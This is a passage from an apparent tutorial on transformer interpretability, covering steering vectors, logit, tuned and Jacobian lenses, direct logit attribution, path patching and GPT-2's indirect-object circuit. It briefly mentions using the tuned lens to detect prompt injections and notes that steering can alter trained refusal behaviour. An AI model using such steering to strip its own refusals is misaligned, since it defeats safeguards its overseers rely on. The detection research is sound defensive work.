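A steering vector added near the output passes through few remaining sublayers, so its direct path along the residual stream can matter more. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traced a vector added at the penultimate layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model for mathematics. The vector acted partly on the unembedding directly and partly through the MLP, and largely bypassed attention.

Steering does not strictly require additive updates. Without a skip path, the first term in the equation would vanish, but the edit could still act through the next layer's response to it. The skip path lets every later sublayer read $v$ directly, rather than only what the next layer computes from it. Choosing where to apply the edit is harder in designs whose layers read a weighted average of earlier outputs or a memory outside the stream.

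### Additive updates do not make a network linear

The computer scientist John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that adding a vector $v$ to the stream need not have a simple effect, even though the stream is a sum. A late stream vector is a linear function of the sublayer outputs, with a weight of one on each, but each output is a non-linear function of the stream below it. An edit can therefore change every later term in the sum, and no simple function of $v$ gives the new total.

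In a linear network, a given edit would have the same effect on every prompt, and doubling the edit would double the effect. Neither is true of the toy model. When the head has found something, adding $(0, -1)$ leaves A's lead at 1. When it has found nothing, the same edit changes the stream to $(1, -1)$, the MLP writes nothing, and A's lead grows from 1 to 2. Adding $(0, -2)$ to $(1, 2)$ also leaves the lead at 1, but doubling that edit to $(0, -4)$ raises the lead to 3.

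Hewitt also points out that a network without skip connections is linear in its layer outputs in the same sense, since its last vector is a weighted sum with a weight of one on the final layer and zero on all the others. This kind of linearity holds for any stack of layers, so it cannot explain why steering works in transformers. Unlike such a network, a transformer has a skip path that gives later sublayers direct access to the edit, but that access does not make their response predictable.

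One part of Hewitt's argument is weaker for standard models. Hewitt defines the MLP with a normalisation after its output matrix, and concludes that what the MLP adds to the stream is not linear in its neurons. A standard pre-norm MLP normalises only its input, so its output is linear in its neurons. The main argument doesn't depend on this, because the neurons respond non-linearly to the stream.

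None of this is evidence against linear features, which are a finding about trained models. Hewitt concludes that researchers should justify steering by its measured results rather than by the architecture. He also offers a possible explanation for why steering works as often as it does. Residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information, and additive edits may work unusually well on such functions.

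There is some indirect evidence for this. For a small edit, a sublayer's response is approximately linear:

$$F(x + v) \approx F(x) + J v,$$

where the Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that records how much each output coordinate changes per unit of change in each input coordinate. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), the error in this kind of approximation grows with the square of the edit's size. That much is true of any smooth function. Predictable steering also requires $J$ to be similar from one prompt to the next, which mathematics does not guarantee.

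Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B. For each layer, they computed 50 Jacobians from different prompts and compared the output directions in which the layer responded most strongly. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on a single topic.

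They then built a steering method that depends on this similarity. It computes one Jacobian per layer in advance, uses them to plan how an edit will propagate, and adds a correction at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, it cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.16% to 0.18%, while the MMLU score fell only from 54.5% to 53.6%. Simple activation addition reduced toxicity to 1.10% and MMLU to 35.8%. But the planned edits raised perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another model, from 8.95 to 12.26.

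So edits do propagate with some regularity in trained transformers. The baseline here, a set of random matrices, cannot show whether residual training is the reason. That would take a comparison with similar networks trained without skip connections. The method's success is also imperfect evidence of linearity, since it measures the stream again at each layer and can correct its own errors. Similarity was weakest in the middle layers, where steering usually works best. For larger edits, there is evidence of clear non-linearity. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the circle of weekdays, the model's behaviour changed in steps.

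### Why the size of the vector matters

Normalisation is one of the two main sources of non-linearity that Hewitt names, along with the MLP. It also explains much of the difficulty in choosing a multiplier. Leaving out its learned constants, RMSNorm turns the steered stream into

$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{x + \alpha v}{\|x + \alpha v\|}.$$

Normalization always scales the stream $x$ to the same length before a sublayer uses it, so the sublayer responds only to the stream's direction. The effect of adding $\alpha v$ therefore depends on how large $\alpha v$ is relative to $x$.

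Suppose $x$ has length 10, and $v$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $x$. With a multiplier of 1, the normalised vector keeps 99.5% of its original component and gains a component along $v$ that is a tenth as large. With a multiplier of 10, the two components are equal, and the original one falls to 71% of its former size. With a multiplier of 100, it falls to 10%. Eventually, a larger multiplier adds hardly any more of the concept and mainly shrinks everything else the sublayers need to read.

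For small edits, the change in the normalised vector is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\alpha}{\|x\|}\left(v - \frac{x^\top v}{\|x\|^2}\,x\right).$$

The bracket removes the part of $v$ that lies along $x$, since lengthening the stream does not change its direction. Because of the factor in front, a given vector changes the direction less where the stream is longer. Panickssery and colleagues cite a finding that the stream's length generally grows exponentially with depth. The skip path carries $v$ at a constant length, so its share of what sublayers read shrinks at each layer unless some sublayers write more in the same direction.

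This makes multipliers hard to compare across layers. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to the same length across behaviours but kept the natural differences in length between layers. They acknowledge that using a constant multiplier in their search may therefore have favoured some layers over others.

### Reliability and the comparison with prompting

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied CAA to Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that steering worked well on some of these sets and poorly on others. It had also found that a vector that worked well on average could have no effect on some prompts, or the opposite of the intended effect.

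Steering tended to be more reliable for behaviours where the differences from individual training pairs had similar directions, and where the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector. Changing the training prompts mattered less. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors with different directions but similar performance. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour, so reliable steering depends on the linear features property.

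Hewitt says steering would be justified if, for example, it worked better than prompting. In the first large comparison, it did much worse. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. Most methods learned from 144 examples per concept. To test steering, they had the model answer general instructions, and a judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. *AxBench* also tested how well each method detected concepts in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

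| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference of means, the basis of CAA, was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but its steering score was about a quarter of prompting's. Linear probes detected concepts just as well, but their steering score was less than half that of difference of means.

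A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor choice to add to the stream. Suppose a concept raises only the first coordinate, while unrelated noise raises or lowers the first two coordinates together. The best probe direction is $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the noise. But adding $(1, -1)$ to the stream also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept leaves unchanged. The difference of means is close to $(1, 0)$ and avoids this problem, though it can't be used to predict how later sublayers will respond.

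Later work narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that Wu and colleagues underestimated SAEs. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to select and describe the features, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters and had scored 0.615 on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular steering methods do not reproduce. Their method, PSR, learns from the activations how strongly to steer each token and compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

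However, AxBench tests for few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and safety. On both models, any activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused greater side effects overall. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, with changes measured on scales from 0 to 2. The last column is the share of the overall improvement that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

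| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 100% |
| PSR at all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 66% |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 46% |

PSR's answers expressed the concept more strongly than prompting's but strayed from the instruction much more often. The overall ranking depends on how one weighs the side effects against each other, and it comes from tests on Gemma-2 models, which are small by current standards.

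These results seem to conflict with those of Panickssery and colleagues, who found that steering alone beat a system prompt alone on four of seven behaviours, and the two together did best on five. But that comparison measured the probability of one of two answer letters, so irrelevant or clumsy text could not lower the score. Panickssery and colleagues also concede that better prompts might have worked better, whereas Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept.

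Steering may have a clearer advantage where prompting fails. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* that prompting works better than most basic uses of steering. After readers responded, he added that steering can change some behaviours learned in training, most notably refusal, in ways that a prompt cannot.

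## The logit lens and its successors

The logit lens converts a residual stream vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as the model does after its last layer. It needs no labels or training, but it assumes that the vector is already in the coordinates used at the output, which the architecture guarantees only after the last layer.

### Stopping the model early

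Let $W_U$ be the unembedding and $N$ the final normalisation. Because the stream is a running sum, the final logits equal

$$W_U\,N\Big(x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)\Big)$$

for any depth $l$. The logit lens sets every later update to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x_l) = W_U\,N(x_l).$$

Removing a sublayer usually changes the outputs of later sublayers, so it differs from deleting that sublayer's term from the sum. The logit lens deletes all the terms after a given depth, which leaves no later outputs to change. It therefore gives exactly what the model would output if it stopped at that depth.

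In the toy model, the lens gives A for the embedding $(1, 0)$, B for the stream after the head, $(1, 2)$, and A again for the stream after the MLP, $(2, 1)$, each time with a probability of 73%. The head's write of $(0, 2)$ is also the MLP's input, and together with the MLP's response of $(1, -1)$ it adds up to $(1, 1)$, which favours neither word. The lens would give the same readings whether B was a provisional answer that the model later replaced or the second coordinate just carried a signal from the head to the MLP along a direction that happens to be B's.

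The first experiments with the lens, in 2020, used GPT-2. The decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues describe in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

### Iterative inference

One explanation for this steady progress is that each layer of a residual network slightly improves a guess that is already in the stream. Researchers call this view iterative inference. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the prediction loss from applying the final classifier directly to $x$. If the updates are small, then

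$$\mathcal{L}(x_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(x_l) + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_i)^\top F_i(x_i).$$

An update that points against the gradient lowers the loss, so training should favour such updates. Belrose and colleagues took this argument from earlier work on image classifiers and tested it on Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, the cosine similarity between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but magnitudes above 0.0006 are rare for random vectors of the same dimension.

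So the layers tend to improve the guess. But a cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the rest could serve other purposes.

They also replaced each of the model's 32 layers with the identity, one at a time. Only replacing the first layer did serious damage. This suggests that neighbouring layers represent information in similar ways, though small differences could still add up over many layers.

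### Additive updates without output coordinates

The logit lens can fail even when every update to the stream is additive. Suppose a variant of the toy model keeps the score of A in the second coordinate and the score of B in the first, until a last MLP swaps them. If the stream is $(p, q)$, this MLP adds $(q - p,\; p - q)$, and the result is $(q, p)$. The MLP needs only two neurons, one for the positive part of $q - p$ and one for the positive part of $p - q$. A linear probe works at every depth, but the logit lens ranks the wrong word higher until the swap.

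The logit lens fails in similar ways on real models. Belrose and colleagues report that it did not give plausible predictions for the GPT-Neo family, BLOOM or OPT 125M. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in an extended version that skips the intermediate layers but keeps the last one. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers, and a token is rarely a sensible continuation of itself.

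One possible reason for this echo is that many models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. When the lens is applied to an embedding in such a model, each word's score is the dot product of its vector with the input word's vector, so the input word usually scores highest. The echo continues until later writes outweigh it. If the toy model shared its weights, the embedding $(1, 0)$ would belong to the word A, so the lens's first reading would only repeat the last word of the prompt. BLOOM and OPT 125M share the matrix, but so does GPT-2, where the echo is much weaker, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

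Even readings that look sensible can be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over a large amount of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. If lens readings behaved like a rational reasoner's beliefs, which do not shift in a predictable direction as evidence arrives, the two averages should match. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

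### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues suggest two causes for these problems. Later layers may write vectors whose average is far from zero, so that the model relies on a constant that the logit lens leaves out. Representations also drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, the farther apart two layers were, the less similar the variances and correlations of the stream's coordinates were.

Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ for each layer, which together they call a translator:

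$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = W_U\,N(A_l x_l + b_l).$$

Training starts with $A_l$ as the identity and minimises the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones, while the model's weights stay fixed. Where possible, the training text came from a held-out part of the model's training corpus. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens in all, and a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

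The tuned lens assumes that one affine map per layer suits every prompt. In tests on models of up to 20 billion parameters, its predictions were closer to the actual next token than the logit lens's, and on GPT-Neo-2.7B they were much less biased. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also transferred well to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of additional divergence.

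"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tests whether the tuned lens depends on information the model uses. It finds the directions whose removal changes the lens's output most, then removes the same directions from the model's residual stream. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens depends on directions that matter to the model, but it doesn't establish that a layer has already reached the prediction the lens assigns to it.

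They also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, in which part of the input tells the model to ignore its instructions. Anomaly detectors given the lens's readings from every layer of Pythia 12B were perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a baseline that measured how unusual the raw vector was at the middle layer did worse on only one task and better on two, so it isn't clear that this application needs output coordinates.

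### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, calculates its map from the layers above instead of training it to match the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens averages the Jacobian (the matrix of responses to small changes) of everything between layer $l$ and the top:

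$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}_l(x_l) = W_U\,N(J_l x_l).$$

The average is over prompts, the position $t$ of the stream vector, and all positions $t' \ge t$. A word can therefore score highly because the vector makes the model more likely to output it several tokens later. Setting $J_l$ to the identity gives the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues computed the average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. For Sonnet 4.5 they stopped at the penultimate layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. Averaging over ten prompts was enough to find intermediate concepts better than the other two lenses did.

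Averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from how the model uses a concept in one particular prompt. The method assumes that the average effect of a small change is a good guide to what a whole stream vector represents. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to phrases.

| Lens | Vector passed to $N$ and $W_U$ | Source of the map | Main assumption |
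|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $x_l$ | None needed | The layer already uses output coordinates |
| Tuned lens | $A_l x_l + b_l$ | Training on the model's final predictions | One affine map suits every prompt |
| J-lens | $J_l x_l$ | Derivatives averaged over prompts | Average effects of small changes describe the whole vector |

### What a lens can add

The logit lens can decode a vector incorrectly, but it has no fitted parameters that could add information. A translator for a stream of 2,560 dimensions has about 6.6 million trained parameters per layer. Belrose and colleagues argue that training a translator to match the model's own output doesn't reward it for learning anything the model hasn't learned. But the translator can still add information that a given layer lacks, because it can learn what later layers usually do and give their result before they have run.

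In the toy model, A leads by 1 at the end whether or not the head has found something. A translator with $A_l = 0$ and $b_l = (1, 0)$ therefore matches the final prediction perfectly while ignoring the stream. It would give A after the head, where the logit lens gives B.

The J-lens cannot add a constant, but it also includes some of the later computation. Suppose the head finds something in a share $s$ of the prompts used for fitting. In those prompts, a unit increase in the second coordinate changes the final stream by $(1/2, 1/2)$. In the others the MLP is inactive and the change is $(0, 1)$. The average Jacobian is

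$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s/2 \\ 0 & 1 - s/2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(1, 2)$ into $(1 + s,\; 2 - s)$. If $s$ is a quarter, the J-lens gives B, like the logit lens. If $s$ is three quarters, it gives A. The reading depends on how often the MLP was active in the fitting data, and not only on the vector.

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that the tuned lens skips ahead in practice. In one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out the colour of a planet that the prompt described but did not name. As depth increased, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave only word fragments in the first 58% of the model's depth, then "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of its difference from the logit lens came from the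 constant $b_l$, which is the same for every prompt.

They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets and large on four. The tuned lens did worst overall. It found almost none of the concepts on the two sets where the reading position came just before a full stop or a new line, so the next token gave little information about the concept.

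The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token at every depth, while the J-lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the model. The comparison of intermediate concepts comes from the J-lens's developers and favors what they designed it to do, but the tuned lens's training objective would lead us to expect its results on both tasks. The tuned lens is the better choice for finding out what the model will say, and the J-lens is better for finding intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues say the logit lens remains very useful in later layers. None of the three gave meaningful readings in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers.

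### Editing along lens directions

Each lens also supplies a direction for every word, and researchers can edit the stream along it to test whether the model uses what the lens reads. Leaving normalisation aside, the score of a word $w$ under the J-lens is

$$u_w^\top J_l x_l = (J_l^\top u_w)^\top x_l,$$

where $u_w$ is the word's row of the unembedding. The J-lens direction is therefore $J_l^\top u_w$, while the logit lens direction is $u_w$ itself.

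Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens gave "Soccer". When they replaced the stream's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal one along "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction of an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction.

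They also measured how much of a concept's representation the J-lens captures. For each concept, they recorded the stream vector just before the model answered a request to talk about it, and subtracted the average vector for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into the part they could build from 16 J-lens directions and the remainder. The J-lens part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. With edits of equal size, swapping the J-lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Some of this gap is expected because the J-lens, by definition, selects directions by their effect on the output. Still, a vocabulary lens seems unable to read most of what the stream holds about a concept.

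Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the two kinds of direction by using each to edit the stream in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. They tested two edits, a push and a swap. The push adds a word's direction at the last token, scaled to the length of the stream vector. The swap acts on the word the question is about. For example, in a question about capitals, it replaces France with Japan in the stream at the token "France", and it succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo". As an upper limit, they also replaced the whole vector at that token with one from a prompt about Japan.

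| Edit | Task | Logit lens direction | J-lens direction | Whole vector copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push: first layer with at least 90% success | Capitals | 7 | 28 | – |
| Push: first layer with at least 90% success | Antonyms | 7 | 22 | – |
| Swap: success at the J-lens's best layer | Capitals | 2% | 73% | 99% |
| Swap: success at the J-lens's best layer | Companies that make products | 16% | 45% | 95% |

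The push results show that output coordinates can be useful for writing to the residual stream at depths where they are poor for reading it. The skip path carries a word's unembedding direction to the end, so a strong push works from layer 7 unless later sublayers cancel it. In the toy model the MLP canceled such an edit, but in Gemma the later layers mostly didn't. Reading a vector at layer 7 is harder because the model may not yet have written its own information along those directions. The average cosine similarity between the two lenses' directions for the same word rose from 0.06 at layer 8 to 0.79 at layer 33.

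For a swap, the later layers have to compute a new answer from the edited word. This favours the J-lens, whose directions reflect how those layers usually respond. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026), which applies the J-lens to Mamba models, also treats success at reading and at editing as separate questions to test.

J-lens swaps succeeded at most 1% of the time on antonyms and translations into French, although copying the whole vector worked for 80% of antonym pairs and 88% of translation pairs. Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens often could not read these words at their own tokens. For "comfortable", it gave formatting symbols until well into the model's layers. Words with more dictionary senses were harder to read, probably because the J-lens averages over contexts and these words change meaning with context.

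Swaps also stopped working after layer 21 or 22, because the model had already copied the relevant information from the edited position to later tokens. Steering vectors in Llama 2 similarly became less effective past a certain depth.

### Readable but not used

Zahedi and colleagues found that in two-step questions, the same word could be read at two tokens, but editing it worked at only one. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first work out Texas and then Austin. Across 25 such questions that Gemma answered correctly, the J-lens typically ranked the state among its top five words at the city token from layer 7, and the logit lens did so from layer 22. The state was also readable with the J-lens at the last token from layer 23.

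Using J-lens directions to swap one state for another at the city token, such as Texas for California, made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same kind of swap at the last token did so in at most 8%. In the Dallas example, the last-token swap made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento".

Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token. The successful swap is strong evidence for the first claim, but the failed swap is weaker evidence for the second, because the J-lens direction may be the wrong way to edit the state at the last token. Copying the entire last-token vector from another question did change the answer from layer 25 on, but that vector could already contain the new capital.

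Zahedi and colleagues also looked for answers in the stream before the model had written any step-by-step reasoning. Among the questions the model answered correctly, the J-lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in the prompt for 92% of single-fact questions, 43% of questions that combined two facts, and 63% of those that needed several steps in a row. A plausible wrong answer ranked first in at most 5% of these questions. On puzzles about arranging objects in order, the correct answer ranked first only 5% of the time, less often than a wrong one. They did not edit the stream in this experiment, so the model may have had the answer early and still relied on the written steps for its final response.

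## Crediting individual attention heads and MLPs

Direct logit attribution (DLA) splits a score from the model's final output among the components that wrote to the stream, whereas the logit lens reads everything written so far as one vector. Analysts use DLA to find out, for example, which attention heads raised one name's score relative to another's.

### Splitting a score

Leaving normalisation aside for now, the logit of a word $w$ is the product of the final stream vector with $u_w$, the word's row of the unembedding. Since the stream is a plain sum, so is the logit:

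$$u_w^\top x_L = u_w^\top x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} u_w^\top F_i(x_i).$$

Each term on the right is one component's contribution to the logit. To explain why the model gives A a higher logit than B, an analyst replaces $u_w$ with $u_A - u_B$. The terms then add up to the difference between the two logits.

An attention block's term splits further, because the block's output matrix divides into one piece per head. If $r^h$ is the weighted average of value vectors that head $h$ computes, the block writes

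$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^H \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r^h.$$

Head $h$ therefore contributes $u_w^\top W_O^h r^h$. Since $r^h$ is a sum over earlier positions, an analyst can also split the head's contribution by the token it came from.

In the toy model, A's lead is the first coordinate minus the second:

| Component | Write | Contribution to A's lead |
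|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(1, 0)$ | 1 |
| Attention head | $(0, 2)$ | −2 |
| MLP | $(1, -1)$ | 2 |
| Sum | $(2, 1)$ | 1 |

DLA depends on three of the five properties. Because updates are additive, the terms sum to the score, whereas with weighted sums the analyst would need to know each weight. Separable components let the analyst trace each term to the head or neuron that wrote it. Output coordinates let the analyst convert each term into a score for a word, but DLA requires them only at the final depth. The skip path carries a layer-3 head's output unchanged to the end, so the head's share of the final score is well defined even if the logit lens misreads the stream at layer 3.

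The analyst must also know which word each row of the unembedding stands for. Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, trained a model of GPT-2 small's size on a secretly renumbered vocabulary. Without the key, attributions to individual words were too noisy to reconstruct a user's prompt, although the computation kept its organisation across layers.

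### Direct and total effects

In the table, the toy model's head lowers A's lead by 2 points, so deleting its term from the sum would raise the lead from 1 to 3. But if we remove the head and rerun the model, the MLP writes nothing either. Its 2 points disappear along with the head's −2, so the lead stays at 1.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe this difference with terms from causal inference. The total effect of changing a component's output is the change in the score when all later components respond. The direct effect is the change in the score when every other component keeps its original output. The indirect effect is the change in the score when the component keeps its original output and only the later components change. Removing the head in the toy example has a direct effect of 2, an indirect effect of −2 and a total effect of 0. With the final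 normalisation held fixed, the score is a plain sum, so the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total.

DLA measures only direct effects. A component that writes at an earlier position gets no credit, since its information can reach the final position only through a later attention head. Removing a component measures its total effect, which can be small even when the component contributes a lot in the intact model.

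Large models show the same disagreement as the toy. McGrath and colleagues measured every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family both ways, on 1,209 prompts that tested factual recall. For most prompts and layers, removing the layer did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done. They had expected removal to do at least as much, because it might also disrupt later layers.

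### Activation patching and path patching

Setting a component's output to zero is a crude way to remove it, because later components may rely on its average output. Researchers therefore often replace the output with its average over many prompts, or with its value from another prompt. The second method is a form of activation patching. The analyst runs the model on one prompt and saves a component's output, then runs the model on a second prompt, substituting the saved output and recomputing everything after it. The change in the score is the total effect of the replacement.

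Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching, which measures the effect along chosen routes. It takes a sender, such as one attention head, and a receiver, which can be the final stream or the queries, keys or values of a later head. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, and save the outputs of both runs.
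2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the altered run and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Save what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the saved value, and let everything after it respond.

In step 2, Wang and colleagues let the MLPs respond to the change, so their direct routes include paths through MLPs. This choice can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose the toy's head finds nothing in the altered prompt. If we freeze the MLP, A's lead rises from 1 to 3, but if we let the MLP respond, the lead stays at 1 and the head appears to have no direct effect. A reported direct effect is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the researchers froze.

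Patching needs less from the architecture than DLA does. Activation patching works on any component whose output we can replace, whether or not the model adds that output to anything. Path patching also requires changing one receiver's input without changing the others'. This is easy when the residual stream is a plain sum, because we can subtract the sender's old output and add the new one.

### The final normalisation

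A real model also divides the final stream by a scale $s$ (under RMSNorm, its root mean square). With the learned constants folded into the unembedding, a component that writes $c$ contributes

$$\frac{u_w^\top c}{s}.$$

Analysts usually freeze $s$ at its value from the original run, so that the terms add up exactly to the model's logit. But the term for $c$ doesn't exactly match how much the logit would change if we deleted $c$ from the sum, because the deletion would also change $s$.

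If we add RMSNorm to the end of the toy model, the final stream $(2, 1)$ has a scale of 1.58 and A's logit is 1.26. With the scale frozen, the embedding contributes 0.63 of this. If we delete the embedding's term and recompute the scale, the stream becomes $(1, 1)$, the scale becomes 1, and A's logit falls by only 0.26, to 1.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small. They compared frozen-scale attributions with exact direct effects on the logit of the correct next token, in 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect.

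Baroni and colleagues then removed normalisation from trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Replacing it everywhere at once ruined the models, so they changed one normalisation at a time and fine-tuned the model between changes. The final models' prediction loss on a filtered text collection was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model with normalisation.

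In GPT-2 small, the attribution error fell to zero, as it must when the last step is linear. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but with normalisation intact had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement. However, the attributions are exact for the modified model, which differs slightly from the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in substituting one for the other.

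Unlike the originals, the modified models are overconfident, perhaps partly because they lose the confidence neurons in the last MLP. A confidence neuron writes a long vector that changes all logits by about the same amount. With a frozen scale, this hardly affects the difference between any two words' logits, so DLA would give the neuron almost no credit. But the long vector also raises $s$, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less certain. Fixing any of three such neurons at its average made predictions worse in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

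Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the score, so it can estimate the effects of many patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. On 480 prompts, removing normalisation did not make its estimates for the residual stream more accurate, although researchers had considered normalisation a major source of its errors. This suggests that the errors come mostly from other non-linear parts of the model.

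### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain a whole behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which makes it about 35 times as probable. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. The altered prompts used for patching replaced the original names with three unrelated ones, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition.

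Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They patched each head's path to the final stream and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head), raised the correct name's lead. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers, because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. On average, 59% of their attention went to the correct name. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the stream vectors of various names through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The original name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

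To find out why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John, Wang and colleagues next patched paths to the name movers' queries. This led them to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they call S-inhibition heads. These heads read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name. They pass on two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. Reversing the name signal reduced the lead from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name.

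Further patching led to heads in earlier layers that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Where they write | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Token after the first "John" | Record which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Signal that the name has appeared before |
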